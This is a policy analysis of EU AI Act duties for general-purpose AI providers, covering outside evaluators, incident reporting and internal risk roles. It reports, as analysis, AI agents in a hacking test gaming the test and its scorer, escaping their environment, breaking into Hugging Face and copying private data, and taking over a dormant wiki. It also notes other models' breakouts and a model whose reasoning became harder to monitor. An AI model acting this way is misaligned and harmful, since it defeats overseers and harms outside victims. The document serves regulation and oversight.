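In the biological example, the outside laboratory might find that the model helps volunteers a lot, where the provider's own test found only a small effect. The provider could still release the model if it had good reasons to trust its own result, perhaps because the laboratory had accidentally given one group more time. But it would have to give those reasons to the AI Office, which would have both results. If the laboratory was right, the provider would be in a worse position than if nobody had warned it.

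If the laboratory finds nothing and someone later uses the model to help cause serious harm, the provider still holds the duties under Article 55. The clean result is evidence that the provider took care, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the provider allowed the laboratory to do. A three-day test of the public version, for example, would prove little about a version without filters. If the laboratory worked carelessly, it may have broken its contract.

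Outside evaluation can therefore help a provider show that it complied, but it can't take over the provider's responsibility. (External auditors who review a company's risk management as a whole have a different task, and they do not take over its duties either.)

### What counts as qualified and independent?

The Code's definitions do not settle difficult cases, and the AI Office is working on more precise requirements. On 12 June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the standards evaluators should meet when providers engage them. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating systemic risks or their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

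The AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, participants responded positively but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its published position is its current view and may change as the field develops.

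Scores would let the AI Office treat independence as a matter of degree, whereas the Code's definition reads as a yes-or-no test. A university laboratory's independence is open to question if it has one small research grant from a provider, but less so than that of a firm that earns most of its income from that provider. Scores could also help providers choose an evaluator before they spend weeks on testing. They would not replace the Code's definition, and a high score for expertise should not make up for a clear lack of independence.

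These requirements concern evaluators that providers engage. The workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, since the Act has separate rules for them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Evaluators who arrive a month before release see a nearly finished model. Some proposals would instead place them inside the company during development. The AI Office has opened registration for a workshop on this idea, according to the European Commission's form for the *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*.

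Hungary wants to go much further. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts could join development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a model they considered dangerous, according to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026). Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December and argued that developers' voluntary promises are not enough.

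Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators a few days after the dispute over the British institute, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In June, he had also called for compulsory outside testing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan in which qualified third parties would test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could accelerate them. Under the plan, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the US aviation authority can ground an unsafe aircraft.

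Compulsory testing also has wider political support. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for it, along with a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a final test misses, such as a model behaving dangerously while the company is using it internally. They could also see which results the company decided not to pursue. But evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may adopt their assumptions, and evaluators who rely on the company's computers, data and schedule are harder to call operationally independent.

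Staffing is another difficulty. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the Office's AI safety unit at just over 40 people. If there are 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's chairs assumed, the unit could send roughly three to eight people to each, but only if it did no other work. Hungary's team could recruit experts from elsewhere, but it would compete for them with the companies and existing evaluators.

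The Hungarian plan would also change who is responsible. An embedded evaluator who only reports leaves the decision with the provider, but officials who can stop a model share that decision. A provider accused of releasing a dangerous model could then reply that the officials had watched its development for months and had not intervened. To prevent this defence, legislators would have to state in the law that the officials' silence is not approval.

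### Who pays, and are there enough evaluators?

The most obvious objection to outside evaluation is that the provider chooses the evaluator and will usually pay it. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The Code forbids financial dependence but doesn't specify how large a fee would create it.

Financial auditing has the same problem, because companies pay their own auditors. EU law allows this, but an auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years running must tell that company's audit committee and discuss safeguards. The AI Office could use a similar threshold in its scores. It could also favour evaluators with public or charitable funding, though they may be slower or have less computing power.

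Measure 3.5 partly addresses the problem, because it gives evaluators free access after release without making them the provider's contractors. If an evaluator paid by the provider missed something before release, another could find it and publish the finding. But someone other than the provider still has to fund this work.

It is also unclear whether enough qualified evaluators exist. The European Commission says that more than 70 organisations attended its December 2024 workshop on model evaluation, which led to a Network of Evaluators. The AI Office chose 20 for the 2026 workshop, but it allowed nine days for applications and wanted experts on a narrow question, so the lower number doesn't show that fewer organisations were qualified. Neither figure measures how many organisations could test a new flagship model for biological or cyber risks within four weeks.

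The field is small enough for roles to overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on a test from SecureBio, and the AI Office has since chosen SecureBio to develop biological evaluations. One team's mistake can therefore affect the regulator as well as competitors that share a test, though the overlap isn't necessarily a conflict of interest.

Stricter standards could make the shortage worse. If the AI Office sets very high standards for evaluators, fewer will qualify, and more providers will be able to say that they searched and found nobody, leaving their models without outside testing. The AI Office could reduce this danger by accepting teams that combine a strong testing organisation with specialists in a particular risk.

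### Do the tests measure the right risks?

A well-qualified and independent evaluator can still use the wrong test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how far widely used public benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The researchers reviewed the documentation of five leading developers and assembled 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which the developers had used. The largest, MMLU, tests knowledge of 57 subjects and supplied 115,700 of the questions. A language model sorted the questions into the Code's categories, and the researchers compared its labels with those human experts had given to a sample of 597 questions.

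On average, 61.6% of the benchmarks' relevant questions tested the tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as fact, 31.2% tested for unreliable performance, and about 7% covered everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, which are the capabilities most relevant to loss of control.

These results show that a provider can't meet the Code by reporting scores on popular benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about the tests that specialist evaluators run, because the researchers chose mostly general tests of knowledge, reasoning and bias, and did not include the SecureBio test in the six. Exam questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model would evade oversight, because evaluators need to give it a task and watch what it does. The Code already calls for such methods, including simulations,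 adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people, and it requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Martino Lena gives a more recent example of the judgements that go into specialist tests, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, but two evaluators who treated refusals differently would report very different levels of danger from the same answers.

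The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released it anyway, relying on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. If other models' reasoning also becomes harder to monitor, the access to chains of thought provided for in Measure 3.5 will be less useful to evaluators.

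Martino Lena concludes that more experts will not solve the problem, because they still grade models against standards that the providers set. Better science alone can't settle what counts as harmful or when testing is sufficient. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where providers make such value judgements, and that providers explain their decision at each one. This would let the Office compare providers without dictating their decisions.

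She is right that an evaluator can't settle how much risk is acceptable, and the Code doesn't require it to. But outside evaluators do more than apply the provider's standard. They can choose a different method, count refusals differently and publish a result that the provider dislikes. Her list would make their work more useful, because the AI Office could see whether a provider and its evaluator disagreed about the model or had only scored it differently.

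## Who must report an incident that involves several organisations?

Safety tests can cause incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but for several days it did not know whose agent it was. During that time, OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave but did not know where they had gone. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act makes the model's provider responsible for reporting such an incident, but how soon it can report often depends on what other organisations tell it.

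### What counts as a serious incident

The provider must report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). According to DLA Piper, many of these terms are undefined or vague, and companies have widely criticised them.

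The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI *system*, but Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of a *model*. A model provider may therefore have to report a failure in a product that another company built. Even a single death can be enough to make an incident reportable.

The Act's list does not include cyberattacks, but Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a separate deadline for reporting them.

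| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Named in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

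The difference matters for break-ins that do little damage. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take precedence over any competing reading, so a signatory could argue that it need not report an attack in which its model only copied a few files. The Commission could reply that the signatory has committed to reporting serious breaches, and that data theft can count as serious harm to property.

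Providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have none of these deadlines, only the Act's "without undue delay".

### What the report contains

The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model concerned and the evidence of its involvement. It also lists the actions the signatory has taken or plans to take, and any it recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns from the signatory's monitoring.

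Other organisations hold much of this information. After a break-in, the provider knows what its model did but may need the victim to describe the damage. The Code requires the signatory to investigate causes and effects, but it does not require anyone else to answer the signatory's questions. The signatory therefore reports to the best of its knowledge and records what is missing.

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Code counts an incident as resolved when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The signatory is the first to judge whether it has done this, so it has some influence over the final deadline.

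The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that providers need procedures for recording information before anything goes wrong. They need these because, according to the Code, the relevant records may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers less reason to advise against reporting.

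### When the clock starts

All four deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory must know that an incident happened, but it only has to suspect with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm.

Suppose that in 2028 an emergency call centre uses a program, built on another company's model, to rank calls by urgency. The program ranks a heart attack as minor and the caller dies. The call centre tells the software firm on 1 March, and the firm at first blames its own ranking rules. On 1 April it discovers that the model had misunderstood the caller's dialect, and it informs the model's provider. The Code gives the provider ten days, until 11 April, to report the death to the AI Office. The provider could therefore meet the deadline and still report almost six weeks after the call centre told the software firm. If the firm never told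 the provider what it had found, the ten-day period might never begin.

The software firm would have a reporting duty of its own. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains, and ranking emergency calls is a high-risk use. The firm would have ten days from learning of the death, so its report would be due on 11 March. The same death would then produce two reports a month apart, one to a national authority about the system and one to the AI Office about the model. Article 73 does not require the firm to tell the model's provider anything, though their contract may. (For medical devices, such as the hospital's program in the earlier example, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because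 medical device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries.)

The European Commission (2025) explicitly excluded Article 55 reports from its draft guidance on Article 73. Article 73 will matter only once the postponed high-risk rules apply, so the example is set in 2028.

Measure 9.1 of the Code is meant to help the provider learn of incidents sooner. Signatories must check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help downstream modifiers, downstream providers, users and other third parties report incidents by telling them about direct channels to the signatory or to the authorities, "if available". This qualifier means the measure does not clearly oblige a signatory to create a channel. Third parties do not have to use these channels, and a software firm that uses one must still file any report required of it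 under Article 73.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the Commission has opened complaint tools for the public and for downstream providers, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These tools serve a different purpose from incident reporting, since a complaint alleges that a provider broke the rules. A firm that has seen a model cause harm may not know whether anyone broke them.

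### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, did most of the damage. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both for a test of how well they could hack. The agents looked for the test's solutions and concluded that Hugging Face might have them.

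The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet and leave each other messages on an internal software service | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious scanning in the research network | OpenAI's responders trace it to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
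| 5 July | Responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the internal service | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders do not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog, the service's maker, and resumes testing | OpenAI and JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but nobody has identified the model |
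| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI has not yet connected the attack with its own agents |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' involvement | The public |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But when it announced the attack, it described the model behind it as "still not known" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies identified the model on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server.

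OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

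OpenAI defined the incident as covering only those dates, which exclude the warnings in May and June and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The investigation is valuable evidence of why the agents acted as they did, which a final report has to explain, but it can't establish whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

### Did OpenAI report in time?

According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) points out that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says that OpenAI reported the incident.

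Both accounts can be true. The break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July, so the Code required an initial report by 25 July. OpenAI published the blog post on 21 July, so a report filed on 24 July, for example, would have been on time but reached the AI Office three days after the news. OpenAI's published timeline does not include the date of its report, so we cannot tell from it whether the company met the deadline.

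If OpenAI filed on the last permitted day, its first update was due by 22 August, four days before it published its findings. The final report was due by 25 October if the incident counted as resolved on 26 August, but this is unclear because some of the protections OpenAI described that day were still under development.

One could also argue that the reporting period began on 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had seized administrator control of an internal service. If this was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer, fairly convincingly, that the agents had disrupted only its own research network, which is far from the harms in the Act's definition. The episode was at least a near miss, but the Code does not require a separate incident report for near misses and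 includes them only as background in reports on more serious incidents.

The reporting deadlines run from when "the Signatories become aware", but the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand what that meant. This probably makes no difference to the Hugging Face deadline, because no outside organisation was known to have suffered serious harm at that point. The ambiguity could matter a great deal if one team knew that a model had caused a death and the reporting team did not.

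The deadlines also favour providers with less monitoring, because they become aware of incidents later and so have to report later. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, and a provider that fails to look for them may breach that part of the duty.

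Hugging Face had no duty to report the attack under Article 55 because it was the victim, not the provider of the models. If the agents obtained personal data, EU data protection law could have required Hugging Face to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. That authority would not necessarily have told the AI Office, and the company could not yet have named OpenAI.

### What if only an unreleased model had been involved?

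Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable can depend heavily on chance, in this case on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was already a commercial product, so OpenAI can't easily argue that the incident concerned only research. The test version had fewer safeguards than the public one, but the Code counts such versions as part of the same model. Sol agents also did some of the damage, including copying private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

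The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model is on the market. OpenAI would have had a much better argument for this exemption if the incident had not involved Sol. OpenAI (2026) first called the other model "pre-release", then a week later described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. If a model never reaches the market, the exemption might always apply.

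The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as something a company does on purpose to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory. The agents' accidental escape fits that definition badly, though one could argue that their test became a real-world test when they reached Hugging Face.

The Commission suggested another route when it told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Under the guidelines, internal use can count if the model is essential to a service for others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A prototype used by a few researchers is unlikely to meet the first test. It could meet the second if its agents stole Europeans' personal data, but then the Act would apply to the model because of the incident. The provider would have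 to report on a model whose risks it had no duty to assess before then.

A stronger argument for requiring a report is that the Commission could rely on its guidelines to treat a research prototype as another version of a released model if both came from the same initial training. The reporting duty would then apply. OpenAI says that its prototype was "comparable in scale" to Sol, but that does not show whether the two shared their initial training. The link to a product is clearer for another internal model, which attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as the later Astra model and differed from it in the final stages of training.

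Recital 115 of the Act also supports the Commission's position, since it states that providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But a recital cannot override the exemption. Bastians and Herbosch's warning therefore seems right for a new model unrelated to any released one, but less so for experimental versions of existing products.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment does not give enough legal certainty, and that the law would need updating if the exemption proved that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Lawyers quoted in press reports disagree and say that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin,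 2026). The Commission may soon have to take a position, as *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it could open formal investigations of both companies in December or January.

The exemption is justified only while the consequences of testing stay inside the laboratory. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour there to measure it, and a duty to report every such result would overwhelm the AI Office and might discourage testing. But once an agent enters another organisation's servers, the victim needs the same information whether or not the model was ever for sale.

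Other AI companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). All these incidents happened during testing, where it is least certain that the Act applies.

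### Incidents without obvious harm

In some other cases, OpenAI's agents used outside websites without causing demonstrated damage. Starting in spring 2026, they occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article notes that the Code sets no clear deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but does no measurable harm.

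Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from the company (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The Next Web took this to mean a report on the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

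In another case, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. Security researchers say the agents tried to exploit a vulnerability in the registry. OpenAI says the agents carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident to report. Even if the agents did attempt a cyberattack, a failed attempt is only a near miss under the Code.

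In both cases, outside researchers made the incident public before OpenAI did, and Hugging Face was the first to announce the break-in at its own company. A reporting duty that falls only on the provider is weakest when the provider has not noticed the problem or does not consider it serious. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, but each company can set its own threshold in such a framework. The AI Office could instead ask signatories to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one can yet show harm. Providers would then not have to judge the damage to another organisation before reporting, and the AI Office could match their reports with those from victims.

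## Who is answerable inside the company?

Before the Hugging Face break-in, different teams at OpenAI saw different warning signs. Article 55 treats the provider as a single company and does not specify who inside it must act on such signs. Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their people, give those people adequate resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Signatories must also describe the division in their Framework.

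### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 separates four jobs. *Risk ownership* means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. *Support and monitoring* means helping the owners and monitoring how they assess and reduce risk. *Assurance* means checking whether all of this is adequate and reporting the result to the board or another independent body. *Oversight* means supervising the whole process.

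A signatory can divide these jobs among five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or an independent council), top executives, operational teams, and, if it has them, internal and external auditors. Each company can choose a division that suits its structure, but the measure also describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient, with a lighter version for small companies.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement | Lighter version |
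|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body | Mainly one member of the board |
| Ownership | The executives who run research and products, with parts delegated to managers below them | No lighter version |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
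| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, supported by internal audit and, as appropriate, outside auditors | The board periodically assesses the company's processes |

The head of research is a sensible owner for a risk because she knows the model and can change it. She also wants to see it released, so a colleague with no product to launch watches how she handles the risk. Banks and airlines have long worked in a similar way. In the "three lines of defence" model, operational managers handle risk, a separate risk function monitors them, and internal audit checks both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed this model for AI companies three years before the Code appeared, arguing that it could close gaps in risk coverage and help boards supervise managers. A known weakness of the model is that people in each line may become less careful because they trust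 the others to catch mistakes.

The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, and only if the arrangement is appropriate for the risks of the company's models. It does not extend to Article 55, because the Code cannot discharge a legal duty, as Schwab and colleagues note.

The lighter version applies to small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", which EU policy defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. It omits the rule that the monitoring executive must stay out of research and product development, so a start-up's head of research could apparently monitor her own work. The board would also be the only check on the processes it oversees. This is reasonable for a company of forty people that cannot afford an audit department. But a start-up with few staff and almost no revenue can train a very capable model with its investors' money, so headcount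 does not reliably indicate how dangerous a company's model is. The AI Office could argue that one supervising director is not "appropriate" for such a model.

### One release decision

Suppose a large signatory wants to release a model on 1 June. The head of product is responsible for managing the risks of the release, and her teams build the safeguards and draft the Model Report. The chief risk officer's staff carry out the risk assessment. They find that a common trick gets past the filters against cyberattacks in 6% of attempts, while the company's acceptance criteria allow 2%.

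The head of product cannot ignore the limit, even if she thinks it is too strict. Under Measure 4.2, the company has to improve the filters or otherwise reduce the risk, and then assess it again. The company could relax the limit only by updating its Framework, and the AI Office would receive the new version within five business days, with a changelog explaining the reasons.

Now suppose the failure rate is 1.9%, and the chief risk officer suspects that real attackers would do better than the testers did. The criteria no longer settle whether to release the model. The Code gives him no veto and does not specify who makes the final decision, so that depends on the company's procedures. In many companies it will be the chief executive. The risk officer can take his objection to the board committee, which can demand further tests if the company's rules allow it. Under the Code, the committee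 has to oversee the process but does not have to approve each release.

Internal audit later checks, for example, whether the company tested the model as its Framework describes, and whether the committee saw the real figures and the risk officer's objection. It does not repeat the tests. Signatories must record their key decisions and show the records to the AI Office on request. A written objection could therefore count against the company if the model later caused harm, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that objections be spoken. An auditor can help by asking why a file contains no disagreement.

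### How the Commission's study interprets Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of these rules. It examines how signatories should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and covers resources and risk culture in less depth.

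The study uses the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect.

These methods can lead to different answers, for example on whether a large signatory may let its head of research monitor the risks of her own research. The wording alone allows this, because the ban on combining these roles appears only in the presumed arrangement, which is optional. But the next measures in the Code mention "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk, and a separate monitoring responsibility has little effect if the person who owns the risk also monitors it. The Code's recitals favour interpretation by purpose. The better answer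 is therefore probably no for a large company, though proportionality might justify the arrangement in a small one.

The study also finds that the three measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. This is only partly reassuring, because the same organisational structure may protect less well at an AI company. A bank's risk officer can draw on decades of data about bad loans, and an airline's on thousands of accident investigations, but an AI company's risk officer may have to judge a danger that has never occurred.

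The European Commission derives implementation priorities for each of the three measures from this analysis, along with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Neither the priorities nor the checklist is binding. Under the Code, signatories should read it in line with AI Office guidance, but a study probably doesn't count as guidance. Still, a signatory that departs from the checklist should expect the AI Office to ask why.

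### What companies publish about these roles

The public versions of companies' safety frameworks say little about who does what. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 is clearest about oversight. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the EU provider of the company's systemic-risk models, and its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. The framework lists officers who may propose changes to it, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems, but it does not say which of them owns, monitors or checks the risks in the Code's sense. It refers to another company document for more detail.

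The Irish board may find it difficult to oversee risk, because directors need information from the people who train the model and some influence over them, and a board in Dublin has no automatic authority over researchers employed by an affiliate in California. Decisions on safeguards follow a different route. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

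Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, gave the final decision on a risk report to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Before they decided, internal experts drafted the report and separate internal reviewers looked for weaknesses in it. The two officers had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors, promptly after approving the report. If the argument for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that competitors' models already posed, the board and the trust had to approve the report themselves.

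This comes close to the Code's scheme. The important difference is that the Responsible Scaling Officer helped decide on releases but also interpreted the policy, oversaw its implementation and received complaints that the company had broken it. Under the Code's presumed arrangement, the monitoring executive must not run research or products. Approving a release is not quite the same as running them, but an officer who has approved a model is badly placed to judge whether the approval followed the rules. Anthropic partly compensated for this with a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures.

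Anthropic has updated the policy four times since then, most recently to version 3.4 in July. It describes the policy as voluntary and keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law. The policy is therefore good evidence of how the company makes decisions, but not necessarily of what it has told the AI Office.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific of the three. Its governance section states, in wording close to the Code's, that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it names no role or committee. Elsewhere in the framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, an earlier version named bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly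 calls the new governance section "thin".

This does not prove a breach of the Code, since the full versions sent to the AI Office may contain the names. But it is hard to see what commercial secret a company protects by withholding the title of the executive who monitors its risks, and without that title outsiders cannot tell whether the executive is independent of the product teams.

### Resources and risk culture

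Measure 8.2 requires the company's leadership to oversee the allocation of resources to the people with these responsibilities. The resources are staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, but the measure sets no amounts. Computing power is on the list because safety testers often need the same chips as the teams training the next model, and a risk officer waiting for spare capacity may get results only after the release. Access to information is just as important, as the scattered warnings at OpenAI showed.

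Under Measure 8.3, signatories must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". This requirement is vague, but leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For instance, an executive who monitors risk is not really independent if their bonus depends on the launch date.

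The Code gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like. Leaders explain the Framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on internal reports. The company also reminds workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and does not retaliate against whistleblowers. Some of these signs are ambiguous. For example, a year without internal reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that employees were afraid to report problems.

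### Staff who report concerns

The Code protects employees less strongly than outside evaluators, who get a firm promise of no retaliation. For staff, it lists the absence of retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The example covers many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad appraisals and a hostile work environment. It applies to people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. It also mentions "publishing" such information, but the sentence is so awkward that it is unclear whether it covers an employee who goes to the press.

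EU law gives employees firmer protection. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation, and if an employee suffers harm at work after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Employees may report directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has a confidential tool for doing so. Employees who go to the press are protected only under stricter conditions, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or when the public is in imminent danger.

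Two groups may fall outside this protection. The directive covers breaches of law, so it may not protect a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though her company has followed every rule. The Code's example would include her because it refers to risks rather than breaches. Many of the people who know most about these models work for American companies in California, where an EU directive may be of little use to them. California's law on frontier AI protects some of them.

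Company policies can fill part of the gap. Under the February version of its policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously and to more than one recipient. If the complaint concerned the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient had to be a board member. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

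### Does anyone pay personally?

An executive who owns a systemic risk is answerable for it to the board, which can cut her pay or dismiss her. The Commission cannot fine her under Article 55, because the duties and fines fall on the company and the Code attaches no personal penalty to any of its four roles. The company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming her, because a chief risk officer's decision to ignore a bad test result counts as the company's own.

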